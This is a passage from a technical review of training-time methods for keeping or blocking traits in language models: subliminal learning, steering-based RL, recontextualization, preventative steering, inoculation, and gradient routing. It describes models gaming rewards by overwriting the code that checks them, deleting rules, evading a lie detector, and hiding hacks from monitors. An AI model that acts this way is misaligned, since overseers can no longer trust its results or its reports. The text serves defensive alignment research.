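For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues compared how often the steered original model and the trained student named the animal. The correlation was 0.75. Steering could not induce a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn those preferences either. But Feng and colleagues transferred preferences for rabbits and frogs in the same model by changing the training settings. Effective steering therefore suggests that students will learn the trait, though poor steering is only weak evidence that they won't.

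Transfer also depends on the student's starting weights. Blank and colleagues found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. When the student was a Qwen model of a different size from the teacher, it gained at most 0.7 percentage points, compared with 65.7 for a student with the teacher's starting weights. Tang and colleagues did detect transfer between models with different starting weights, sizes and architectures, but it was usually much weaker, so students with new weights need to be considered separately. The company with the flattering model gets the full effect because its student has the same starting weights as the teacher.

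### The LoRA dispute

Blank and colleagues trained most of their students with LoRA matrices of rank 8. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the added matrix can change a layer's output. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer peaked at an intermediate rank, 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. If subliminal learning were only an artefact of LoRA, a company that trains all of a model's weights could ignore it.

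Blank and colleagues also saw no transfer from prompted teachers when they trained all the weights of three models, but full fine-tuning did pass on the vectors of steered teachers. The cosine between the student's change and the teacher's vector exceeded 0.3 for every vector, compared with 0.5 under LoRA, and the students' behaviour shifted less. Steering vectors are therefore a more serious concern for a full-scale run than the experiments with prompted teachers suggest.

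Feng and colleagues resolve much of the disagreement. Nief and colleagues had compared all ranks at one learning rate, which was too low for the smallest ranks. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the peak in the middle disappeared, and transfer was strongest at rank 1. The amount of data made an even larger difference:

| Training data from a cat-loving teacher | Rank 1 | Full fine-tuning |
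|---|---|---|
| 25,800 number lists | 87% name cats | 3% name cats |
| 500,000 number lists | Strong transfer | Strong transfer |

Repeating a small dataset did not make up for having fewer examples. High-rank students trained for 40 passes over 10,000 lists still had a weaker preference than those trained for two passes over 25,800 lists.

Feng and colleagues suggest that a student with many trainable weights and few lists to train on can fit each list separately. Training fewer weights or adding lists favours a simpler solution, such as a single vector that helps fit all the lists. Penalising the size of the weights had the same effect. With 10,000 lists, the penalty raised the share of cat answers from 0% to about 80% in students of rank 128.

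This means that full fine-tuning offers little protection in a full-scale run, which uses far more data than these experiments. A small pilot can show no sign of the edit even though the full run will absorb it. When the teacher was steered, full fine-tuning on 10,000 lists passed on all three preferences that Feng and colleagues tried, although they ran each test only once.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, doesn't reliably prevent transfer either. Blank and colleagues found transfer with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, but not with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). They traced the difference to a small share of LoRA weights whose very large gradients dominated the SGD updates and obscured the weak signal along the vector. Later experiments contradict the claim that transfer requires an adaptive optimiser such as Adam.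 Feng and colleagues got transfer with SGD and a much larger learning rate after 4,500 steps on 100,000 different lists, but not after the same number of steps on 10,000 repeated lists. Tang and colleagues saw it with SGD and full fine-tuning in a small Pythia model.

Nief and colleagues also found that a rank-8 student fine-tuned under a system prompt naming ChatGPT chose wolves 97.9% of the time under that prompt and 0.9% of the time under Qwen's default prompt. Tests for absorption should therefore use the system prompt from the training data as well as others. Training on a mix of many system prompts may produce a more general change, but these experiments do not settle that.

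Distillation from a teacher's probabilities needs less text. In one of Tang and colleagues' set-ups, the edit reached the student even though the student wrote all the training text and the edited teacher only supplied the probabilities to match. A few hundred different texts gave about 90% of the transfer that 20,000 gave. In a variant that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, removing animal names from the loss reduced transfer sharply but not to zero.

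All these experiments deliberately hide the trait in the training data. But conversations from a model steered against flattery visibly contain plain answers, so a model trained on them should learn much of the trait by ordinary imitation. The hidden signal matters most for the side effects, because developers can't rely on filters to remove them.

### VSPO: steering as a way to explore

To build the vector that *VSPO* trains into the weights, Zhang and colleagues ask a stronger model to rewrite answers in two opposite styles, such as expert and elementary. They average the difference in the trained model's activations across 200 such pairs at each layer, choose the layer where the difference is strongest, and rescale that layer's vector to a standard length.

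Each group of answers then covers several steering strengths, such as −0.3, −0.15, 0, 0.15 and 0.3. With the bonus for strength, the reward for answer $g$ is

$$r_g = r_{\text{task}} + c\,\alpha_g$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ usually measures correctness, $\alpha_g$ is the steering strength and $c$ sets the size of the bonus.

Suppose $c = 1$ and all five answers are correct, with a task reward of 1. The total rewards run from 0.7 to 1.3, and the advantages are −1.41, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1.41, so the update favours the most strongly steered answer, the one at 0.3. If that answer is wrong and its task reward is 0, the advantages become −0.34, 0.17, 0.69, 1.20 and −1.71. The update then favours the answer at 0.15 most and pushes hardest against the one at 0.3. The task reward therefore limits how far the model follows a vector that harms its answers.

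The bonus depends on the strength at which the software applied the vector, not on the answer's content. This removes the need for a judge, but the bonus then rewards all of the vector's effects, including unwanted ones. Only the task reward can distinguish the wanted effects from the unwanted ones.

Steering helps most when the wanted behaviour is rare. Suppose the behaviour in the two-answer example has a logit of −3, so the model shows it 4.7% of the time. Rewarding it directly, without steering, gives a push of $0.045D$. If half the answers get a vector that adds 3 to the logit, the other half get one that subtracts 3, and the bonus for the two halves differs by $D$, the push is $0.124D$. Copying stops at the strength of the vector, but the bonus keeps pushing as long as the vector still makes a difference, so a penalty for drifting from the reference model, or the end of training, has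 to stop it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the unsteered model after training. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Another language model scored how expert each explanation sounded, so higher scores are better when the target style is expert and worse when it is elementary.

| Method | Expert aim: style score | Accuracy (%) | Elementary aim: style score | Accuracy (%) |
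|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.3 | 44.0 | 26.3 | 44.0 |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers | 45.0 | 66.3 | 21.4 | 64.9 |
| GRPO with a reward for style | 30.6 | 63.5 | 25.8 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with a style instruction during sampling only | 30.5 | 59.2 | 26.1 | 52.9 |
| VSPO | 64.3 | 75.4 | 12.4 | 73.7 |

VSPO changed the style most and had the highest accuracy. Its advantage in style was smaller on the MATH problem set, where it scored 46.1 for the expert aim, compared with 43.1 for fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers. For the elementary aim, it scored 19.9, almost the same as the 20.1 from a style instruction. In a test of concise reasoning on MMLU-Pro, VSPO reached 60.8% accuracy with about 2,345 tokens per answer, while GRPO with a length penalty reached 59.1% with 2,617.

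Steering may have worked better than instructions partly because steered answers were closer to the model's normal writing. The original model gave them higher probability than answers from prompting or rewriting. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for a simple choice among fixed actions, VSPO needs fewer updates than an ordinary style reward if steering favours the best action strongly enough. This guarantee does not hold if the vector is poorly aligned.

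VSPO is relevant to safety edits because it shows that reinforcement learning can deliberately train a vector's effect into the weights while the model gets better at its task. In these tests, the wanted behaviour did not conflict with the task reward. If a company's users rewarded flattery, training against flattery would conflict with that reward, and the company's bonus for avoiding flattery would have to outweigh the users' preference.

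### Steering during the update instead

Chen and colleagues reverse the arrangement. They fine-tune on reference answers with the vector on in the update pass, then turn it off to test the model. On GSM8K (school maths problems), this raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 59.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 64.1%. Random vectors lowered it to 54.8%, so the vector's direction mattered. The trained model did worse when the vector was turned back on for testing. Chen and colleagues think the vector supplied the style and format of the reference answers, which left the weights to learn more of what makes an answer correct.

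Their reinforcement-learning method, which ranks wrong answers without steering the model, raised the accuracy of three models on GSM8K by 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points.

The two approaches use a vector for nearly opposite purposes. VSPO trains the weights to reproduce the vector's effect, while Chen and colleagues' fine-tuning applies the vector during training so that the weights don't have to produce that effect. Leaving a safety vector on during the update may therefore not help make its effect permanent.

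### Changing the prompt between sampling and update

The edit can be a prompt instead of a vector. Context distillation adds an instruction during sampling and removes it for the update. The style-instruction baseline in Zhang and colleagues' experiments used this method. Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) extend it in *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*. They sample answers under a prompt that discourages some misbehaviour, or under a neutral one, then compute the update as if the model had answered a more permissive prompt.

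Suppose that, in the two-answer example, an instruction to be honest lowers the logit for lying by 3 and an instruction to lie raises it by 3. Copying answers then changes the weights as follows:

| Prompt while sampling | Prompt in the update | Final $w$ for lying |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Neutral | −3 |
| Neutral | Lie | −3 |
| Honest | Lie | −6 |
| Lie | Neutral | +3 |

When the update prompt is an instruction to lie but the training data contain few lies, training has to change the weights to counteract the prompt. The model then also lies less under a neutral prompt.

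Azarbal and colleagues tested the method on rewards with known flaws. In one test, users told GPT-4.1-mini how they would score its answer, for instance by counting keywords. The researchers sampled 50 answers per prompt and fine-tuned the model on the one with the best score. When they used the same prompt for sampling and fine-tuning, the model learned to exploit the scoring rule, whether the prompt encouraged this, discouraged it or was neutral. When the fine-tuning prompt was more permissive than the sampling prompt, exploitation fell below its level before training. A general invitation to overfit to the criteria worked better than one that described the exact trick. This is useful when developers don't know what behavior their reward will encourage.

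Another test used coding problems with three visible test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program failed that case, and a program written to pass all three earned the most reward.

They also tested a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. In the reward model's training data, a truthful answer scored 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. Lies would therefore average −0.1, but a model that learned to evade the detector could score twice as high as an honest one. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on this reward with GRPO for about 300 steps, using four contrasts between the sampling and update prompts: honest to lie, honest to neutral, neutral to lie, and neutral to misbehave. All four got more reward than ordinary GRPO when lies counted as zero.

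The two-answer example explains only some of this. Sampling under an honest prompt produces fewer lies for the reward to reinforce. But with GRPO's mean baseline, the average update doesn't depend on the probability in the update pass, so changing only the update prompt should make no difference. It may have helped because a real model's weights can respond differently to different prompts. If the update rewards a lie after an instruction to lie, the model can learn to lie when told to, without becoming less honest elsewhere. Azarbal and colleagues give a similar explanation and add that the model may also learn the difference between the two prompts subliminally.

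The method has a cost when the reward is already good. With a detector that caught 95% of lies, the results were:

| Training | Deceptive answers (%) | Reward, with lies counted as zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 4.4 | 1.90 |
| Neutral while sampling, lie in the update | 6.0 | 1.71 |

The 1.6-percentage-point gap in deception between the two trained models is about one and a half times its standard error, so it could be due to chance, but recontextualization brought no benefit here. It also slightly reduced instruction-following in some tests, which is unsurprising because it trains models on answers that ignore part of the prompt.

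The conference version of the paper (2026) adds tests in which the method kept models from overwriting the code that evaluates them and from becoming sycophantic. Reversing the contrast, by encouraging misbehaviour during sampling and removing the encouragement for the update, made models misbehave more, even with perfect filtering. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes a related method that changes only the training prompt and works on a fixed dataset. With two of four such prompts, Qwen2-7B trained entirely on examples of reward hacking ended up better than it started.

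### When to keep the steering on

Absorption preserves an edit when the update copies the edited outputs or a reward favours the edited behaviour, unless the selection of data favours the opposite behaviour more strongly. Suppose the company with the flattering model keeps flattering conversations five times as often as plain ones. Steering has lowered flattery to 4.7% of answers, and this selection raises it to 20% of the training data. Training the unsteered model to copy those data leaves it flattering users in 20% of its answers, well below its original 50%. The users' preference would cancel the edit completely only if it led the company to keep flattering conversations about 20 times as often as plain ones.

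The edit's side effects may be as strong in the student as its intended effect. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals or cities and measured how the student's probability of giving each of 30 possible answers changed. In 75.3% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. For example, when the teacher preferred emerald, the student's probability of answering "green" could rise more than its probability of answering "emerald". An edit against flattery might similarly affect politeness or agreement with correct users, although nobody has tested that in these experiments.

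Zhao and Zhong also found a way to anticipate such effects. They steered the original model with each teacher's vector and recorded the change for every answer. Across twelve settings, the correlation between these changes and what the students learned ranged from 0.35 to 0.81. Before training on steered outputs, an engineer can do the same with a safety vector and a list of neighbouring behaviours.

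Abilities can pass to a student in the same way as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a 35-billion-parameter model became better at counting letters after training on 11,000 filtered answers that a teacher gave to ordinary instructions. The teacher had started from the same model and learned to count letters.

If developers train on steered outputs and then leave the vector on, they apply the edit twice. Training rarely absorbs the whole edit, so they should usually weaken the vector rather than remove it. If training absorbs 60% of an edit worth −3, the model in the two-answer example flatters 14% of the time with the vector off and 0.8% with it fully on. Running the vector at 40% of its old strength restores the intended 4.7%. Developers have to measure the effect and adjust the strength again after every later round of steered sampling.

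Too strong an edit can remove the distinction it depends on. When Blank and colleagues steered models too strongly towards an animal, the models named it even when asked for their least favourite animal. A model edited twice as strongly against flattery might withhold praise from work that deserves it.

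## Intervening only during the update

Compensation is a problem when an edit suppresses flattery, because training changes the weights to produce flattery despite the edit. If developers instead use an edit that adds flattery during the update, training changes the weights to reduce it, and that change remains after the developers remove the edit. Several methods use this effect to fine-tune a model on data that contain an unwanted trait without teaching it the trait or needing an edit in the finished model.

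### Preventative steering

Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed preventative steering in *Persona Vectors* (2025). The developer finds a steering vector for the unwanted trait, adds it to the activations during fine-tuning, and removes it afterwards. In the two-answer example, this kept $w$ at 0 when 95% of the training answers were flattering, so the model still flatters half the time rather than 95% of the time once the vector is removed.

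Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, tested the method on a more extreme trait. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 4,681 malicious answers while adding an "evil" vector at one layer. They then removed the vector, and a second language model scored the new answers for malice from 0 to 100. To see what else the vector blocked, they also ran the training with the malicious answers written in capital letters, a harmless habit that the model ought to pick up:

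| Vector strength in fine-tuning | Malice score | Capital letters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 98.5 |
| 1 | 61.1 | 96.5 |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 80.5 |
| 2 | 32.5 | 57.9 |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 11.0 |

At strength 1, the vector prevents about a third of the malice with almost no downside, but at the strengths that prevent most of it, the model also fails to learn the capitals.

In the two-answer example, copying ends at the same $w$ wherever it starts, because $w$ and the vector together have to match the data. Preventative steering should therefore also remove a trait that a model already has. Grant and colleagues tested this on a model they had already trained to a malice score of 91.7. Further training on malicious data with steering lowered the score to about 30 at strength 2 and about 3 at strength 9. At every strength, the final score was within about three points of the score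 they got when starting from the original model.

At the strengths that work best, the vector overshoots the data, and training has to push the activations back. Turning the vector on lowered the average loss on the malicious data slightly at strengths up to 1, but at strength 2 the loss was 3.97 nats per token, compared with 3.70 without the vector. With the vector removed, the trained model's activations lay further from the malicious side than the original model's, so the weights had learned to counteract the vector. A common explanation for the method is that the vector accounts for the malice in the data and leaves less of it for the weights to learn. This is incomplete, because it predicts that the loss should fall when the vector is on.

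### Steering against the trait during the update

What happens with the opposite sign depends on how the loss changes with the vector's strength. If the software adds $\epsilon v$ to the activation at every token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to that activation, then, as Grant and colleagues point out,

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \epsilon} = \sum_t v^\top g_t$$

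Gradient descent tends to lower the loss, so the update tends to push the activations towards the trait if a larger $\epsilon$ would lower the loss, and away from it if a larger $\epsilon$ would raise the loss. On the malicious data, the loss was lowest at a strength of 0.75. Subtracting the vector puts the model below that point, so the update should push the activations towards malice, and they have to move further than in ordinary fine-tuning to reach the lowest loss. In the two-answer example, training on data with 95% flattery while a vector subtracts 3 from the logit brings $w$ to 6, and the model then flatters more than 99% of the time once the vector is removed.

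Subtracting a flattery vector works while users are talking to the model, so an engineer could easily make the mistake of leaving the subtraction on during fine-tuning as a precaution.

Direct measurements of the mistake are scarce. In the closest experiment, Grant and colleagues left the activations alone and altered the gradient so that its component along the evil vector always pushed towards malice, at every layer and token. One pass over harmless answers then raised the malice score from 0 to 97.7. When they forced the push away from malice, training on malicious answers gave a score of only 0.5, compared with 90.0 normally. The same changes along a random direction made almost no difference. The sign of the push clearly matters, but this intervention is much blunter than subtracting a vector. When they forced the push towards malice on malicious data, the model's coherence score fell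 from 89 to 31.

Another experiment tests the two-answer prediction with the sign reversed. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, Chen and Arditi (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on its own answers, adding a vector for a bad trait during the update only. Training on these answers without the vector should not change the model's habits. With the vector, sycophancy and hallucination fell from their low starting levels to about zero, with almost no change on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. If the effect is symmetric, subtracting a sycophancy vector while training a model on its own unsteered answers would make it more sycophantic.

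### Learning new facts

Fine-tuning on harmless data can have bad side effects too. A model that trains on facts it has never seen may learn the facts, but it may also become readier to state things it doesn't know. Chen and Arditi took 1,000 facts from after Qwen2.5-7B's training cutoff, turned each into 20 short conversations, and fine-tuned the model on them. They tried two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level:

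| Training | Correct answers on the new facts (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, hallucination vector subtracted afterwards | 37 |
| Hallucination vector added during fine-tuning only | 79 |

Preventative steering also left MMLU scores intact, while steering after training lowered them. However, preventative steering reduced recall of the new facts by 14 percentage points, perhaps because the vector also supplied some of the tendency to answer that recalling a new fact requires.

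Preventative steering has been much less effective on data made of hallucinated answers. In Grant and colleagues' experiments, it lowered Qwen2.5-7B's hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0 at strength 9, and it had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B. They steered a single layer, whereas Chen and Arditi steered every layer and trained on true statements. Either difference could explain the weaker results.

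Grant and colleagues could have predicted the failure on Qwen3-4B. Before they added the trait vector, the gradient on the hallucinated answers already pointed away from it, so there was no push towards the trait for the vector to reverse. Checking this takes one forward and backward pass over a few hundred examples, which is worth doing before a long training run. A favourable result doesn't guarantee success, since the gradient for hallucination on Qwen2.5-7B also looked favourable.

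### Side effects on refusal

A vector for one trait can change others. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers at vector strengths from 0 to 3, in steps of 0.25, and then tested whether each model still refused harmful requests. The table shows the results for hallucination. Attack success is the percentage of HarmBench test requests that the model answered harmfully.

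| Model | Attack success, strength 0 (%) | Attack success, strength 3 (%) | Hallucination score, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0 | 22.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3 | 4.4 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2 | 6.3 | 70.0 |

The hallucination vector had a far larger effect on refusal than on hallucination. Most of the fall in attack success came at strengths up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96. MMLU varied by at most 2.1 points within each series of runs, so a developer who checked only general ability and the target trait would have missed the change in refusal.

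The change here was welcome, but the vector may only have kept the hallucinated answers from eroding refusal. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 72% of harmful requests after training on those answers and 20% after training on sycophantic ones. These results therefore don't show that the vector would make an undamaged model safer. The improvement was also smaller on XSTest, which uses a different set of unsafe requests. The two Qwen models still complied with roughly 25–43% of them at the higher steering strengths.

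The tests gave mixed results for sycophancy steering. On Llama-3.1-8B, attack success on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe XSTest requests fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On Qwen2.5-14B, HarmBench attack success started and ended at 48%, while XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%. The score on a third test, StrongREJECT, fell from 67% to 61%, an improvement. Each point in the audit is a single run without confidence intervals, so the small sycophancy shifts could be noise. The fall under hallucination steering is much less likely to be noise because it appeared in all three models.

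### Removing a direction during fine-tuning

Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) removes a direction from the activations during fine-tuning instead of adding one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* used a projection of this kind to prevent broad misalignment. The removal changes what later layers receive, and it also changes the gradient. If $h'$ is the activation after removing a direction $d$ of length 1 from $h$, then

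$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L} = \nabla_{h'} \mathcal{L} - d\,(d^\top \nabla_{h'} \mathcal{L})$$

so the update can't use that point in the network to strengthen the direction. Helena Casademunt, who led the work on CAFT, tested the two effects separately. One variant removed the component from the activations but let the gradient through, and another left the activations alone and blocked the gradient. The two models responded in opposite ways:

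| Intervention during fine-tuning | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Change activations only | Almost as good as CAFT | No reduction in misalignment |
| Block gradients only | Did not work | Most of CAFT's effect |
| Steering vector that worked | Same way as the ablation | Opposite way |

Removing a component can be a form of preventative steering. Suppose a model's activations along $d$ are usually around −4, and values nearer 0 are associated with misalignment. Ablation sets them to 0, which moves them towards misalignment. Casademunt's steering results suggest this happened in the first model. She replaced the ablation with a constant vector based on the average component the ablation would remove. This vector worked in the first model when it shifted activations in the same direction as the ablation, and in the second when it shifted them in the opposite direction.

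If that reading is right, changing only the activations in the second model steered it against misalignment during the update, which should have made misalignment worse. The result instead resembled ordinary fine-tuning. The steering was probably too weak to show much effect, since Casademunt had to scale her vectors up three to five times to get close to CAFT's full effect.

Blocking gradients may have failed in the first model because later layers could learn to read more from the existing direction, or because training found other misaligned directions. She suggests the second model may have had no alternative that was easy enough to learn. Grant and colleagues saw a similar failure with malice. When they removed the gradient's component along the evil vector at every layer, ordinary training still reached a score of 89.6, compared with 90.0 without the removal.

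Blocking a direction may also protect a model only temporarily. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports up to 95% less emergent misalignment when training discouraged the model from strengthening a small, fixed set of internal features. Under prolonged fine-tuning the misalignment came back, apparently through other features or layers, as refusal did in the ablated models. CAFT is therefore a better fit when the concept does little to help the model predict the training data. When the concept does help, preventative steering has the advantage of supplying it from outside the weights. Casademunt also sees a use for CAFT when a model should ignore a kind of information altogether, such as a misleading correlation.

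### Inoculation prompts and adapters

Inoculation prompting is the prompt-based counterpart of preventative steering. The developer adds an instruction asking for the unwanted trait to each training example, then removes it after training. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers already exist, so the instruction affects only the update. In reinforcement learning, the usual version also includes the instruction when the model generates its answers, which can encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Recontextualization avoids this by changing the prompt between sampling and the update.

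According to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026), MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production reinforcement learning.

Inoculation is at least as hard to limit to one trait as a vector is. When Grant and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the malicious answers in capitals with a single instruction to be cruel, its malice score was only 1.8, but it also learned little of the capitalisation, writing just 2.4% of its letters in capitals. With one of three such instructions picked at random for each example, the model scored 32.7 for malice and wrote 50% of its letters in capitals. With ten instructions, it learned most of the malice. The effect on other traits also depends on which tokens the loss covers. In a test with Spanish answers in capitals, an instruction to speak Spanish kept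 the model from learning to answer in Spanish in every version. The model learned 35% as much capitalisation as it would have without the instruction when the loss covered all tokens, and 92% as much when the loss covered only the answers.

Unlike the vector at strength 2, the malicious instructions lowered the loss, from 3.70 to 3.36 nats. This fits the idea that the prompt makes the data more predictable and so leaves the model less to learn. The same idea may also explain why prompts did little for models that already had the trait. No set of prompts removed more than 1.6 points from the starting score of 91.7, whereas steering removed up to 88. Such a model already gives malicious answers a high probability, so training changes it little in any direction.

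The main safety concern is that the model may learn the trait and express it only in certain contexts. *Inoculation Prompting* describes models trained on insecure code with an instruction to be malicious. They behaved well by default, but the prompt "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, and a prompt about writing insecure code did so to some degree. Riché and colleagues found that the trait could return under prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its sentence structure, or shared a keyword with it.

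They propose putting the trait into a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights, instead of a prompt. They first train this adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. They then freeze it, leave it switched on while a second adapter trains on the real data, and keep only the second one. The first adapter's training data can come from an unrelated source. A random frozen adapter gave no protection, so the adapter needs to contain the trait.

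This works even for traits that no prompt can bring out. In one test, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher. The model couldn't write in this cipher on request, so an inoculation prompt didn't stop it from learning the cipher. With an adapter already trained on the cipher, the model learned to speak French without reliably learning to encode it.

Riché and colleagues compared the methods across nine set-ups, each with one trait to learn and one to avoid. The basic adapter strongly suppressed the unwanted trait, but the model retained less of the wanted one than with prompts or preventative steering. Two variants that adjust the adapters' strength during training kept more of the wanted trait but suppressed the unwanted one less. CAFT did worse than these methods on average. The confidence intervals are wide, and the ranking varied between set-ups. The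 basic adapter had a clearer advantage in the contextual tests, where it left no new trigger prompts in any of the three set-ups examined.

### Routing unwanted learning into removable weights

Inoculation adapters need examples of the trait before the main training starts, whereas gradient routing lets the removable weights learn the trait during that training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which masks gradients according to the data so that each kind of example updates only chosen parts of the network. A developer adds spare weights, sends the updates from unwanted examples to those weights, and deletes the weights after training. When the developer can label only a few of the unwanted examples, this can work better than filtering out the labelled ones, because unlabelled examples may also rely on features that the spare weights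 have already learned. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) developed the method further for mislabelled pretraining data.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, adapted gradient routing to reward hacking and called their version GRAFT. They freeze a trained model and add two sets of neurons to every feed-forward block, a retain set and a forget set. The model samples answers with both sets on, and a monitor flags those it classifies as hacks. Unflagged answers update both sets, while flagged answers update only the forget set, with twice the usual weight. After training, they delete the forget set.

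The monitor's flags never change an answer's reward, so evading the monitor doesn't increase the model's reward. But the model will eventually have to work without the forget set, and this part of the training doesn't optimise it in that form. Ward and colleagues therefore mix in updates with the forget set off, ideally on a related task that offers no opportunity to cheat.

In the main test, Qwen3-8B solved number puzzles by returning both a solution and the program that checks it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passes, by deleting the rule against reusing numbers, or by switching to an easier puzzle. The monitor detected only the first trick. Under ordinary GRPO, the model cheated in most answers. When a flag from the monitor lowered the reward, the model stopped using the detectable trick and deleted the rule in about 26% of answers. With GRAFT, it used the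 detectable trick in up to 38% of answers while both sets were on. After the researchers deleted the forget set, it almost never cheated in any way. On a version of the puzzles that allowed no cheating, its success rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

In a control run, every answer updated both sets, and the researchers still deleted one of them at the end. That model cheated in about 22% of answers, so the routing itself made a large difference. Preventative steering and inoculation prompts also reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it, and the models trained with them solved fewer puzzles.

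The two-answer example suggests why preventative steering is harder to use in reinforcement learning. With a mean baseline, a vector applied only during the update has no effect on average. A vector also applied during sampling can make cheating so common that rewards hardly vary. If 95% of answers cheat, the push towards cheating falls to about $0.05D$, but few honest answers remain for the update to reinforce.

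GRAFT can fail for the same reason. In some settings the model with both sets on produced only hacks, so honest problem-solving never got rewarded. Useful skills may also end up in the forget set and be removed along with it. And if the features that the forget set learns from detected hacks don't generalize to undetected hacks, the retain set can learn the undetected ones.

Ward and colleagues consider several reasons why undetected hacks usually disappeared too. In the puzzle test, the detectable trick already earned full reward, so the model had little to gain from finding another, and the other tricks never spread. That can't explain some tests on a much smaller model, SmolLM2-135M, in which undetected hacks continued throughout training until the researchers deleted the forget set. In those tests, the forget set may have made all hacks so likely that the retain set had little to learn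 from them, or it may have taken most of each update. They have only limited evidence for either explanation.

They also tried a supervised version on Qwen3-32B, using transcripts of coding agents. Half of the transcripts contained hacks, and they labelled a fifth of those. They tested the trained model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. It never did, whereas the untrained model and a model trained only on clean transcripts cheated on about 30% of the tasks. This shows how strongly routing can suppress a behaviour, though refusing an explicit instruction isn't necessarily desirable. Without that prompt, most methods cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, too few to tell the methods apart. They did only one training run per method.

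GRAFT's training transcripts are unsafe to reuse because they come from the model with the forget set on. A developer who wants data for another model should first delete the forget set and then sample new transcripts.

### Using a steering vector to choose the route

GRAFT needs a monitor that recognises at least some hacks. In July 2026 an independent experiment, which Ward and colleagues mention as concurrent work, tested a steering vector instead. The vector was the average difference in activations between hacked and honest solutions to about 20 programming problems. During reinforcement learning of Qwen3-4B, the software compared each answer with the vector to decide which adapter to update.

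This cut hacks from 32% to zero, but the vector was separating answers by which model wrote them, not by whether they were honest solutions or hacks. The experiment included hacked answers from another model to save time, and almost any meaningful direction could separate that model's writing from Qwen's. A vector for the difference between vampires and werewolves worked just as well, and a random one reduced hacks to 9%.

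When Qwen wrote all the answers itself, the vectors were poor classifiers. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives extra weight to avoiding false alarms, no vector that used only the example pairs scored above 0.5. Even a direction fitted to the true labels reached 0.69, so better example pairs alone would probably not have solved the problem.

A second approach, which used no classifier, started one adapter in the direction of hacking and the other in the opposite direction, trained both on all the data, and then deleted the first. The hack rate fell from 53% to 19.5% after the deletion. When the starting directions were reversed, the hack rate after deletion was 22%, so much of the reduction may have come from deleting half of the added weights, regardless of their starting direction.

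## Selecting training data with a filter or monitor

Gradient routing uses a monitor to decide which weights an answer updates. More simply, a monitor can decide whether the model learns from an answer, or how much reward the answer gets. The model then samples freely, and the edit reaches its weights only through this selection. How well this works depends on which answers the monitor misses and how strongly the rest of the pipeline favours those answers.

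### How much a filter has to catch

Like the two-answer example, the calculation here is an illustration and comes from no paper. Suppose a pipeline samples answers, drops the ones that a monitor flags, and fine-tunes the model until it reproduces the remaining data. The monitor catches a behaviour with probability $c$ and never flags clean answers. User ratings or a reward model also affect the data, so that an answer with the behaviour counts $r$ times as much as a clean one. If the ratio of answers with the behaviour to clean answers is $x$ in one round, in the next it is

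$$x' = (1-c)\,r\,x$$

so the behaviour gains on clean answers only if $(1-c)r$ exceeds 1. When $r$ is 2, a monitor has to catch more than half of the behaviour, and when $r$ is 20 it has to catch more than 95%.

A single catch rate can hide large differences between forms of a behaviour. Suppose a trait has a common form, which makes up 9% of outputs and which the monitor catches 95% of the time, and a rare form, which makes up 1% and which it catches 20% of the time. With $r = 2$, the common form shrinks to a tenth of its size relative to clean answers in every round, while the rare form grows by a factor of 1.6:

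| Rounds of training | Common form (%) | Rare form (%) | Outputs the monitor flags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 10.4 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 55.0 | 11.0 |

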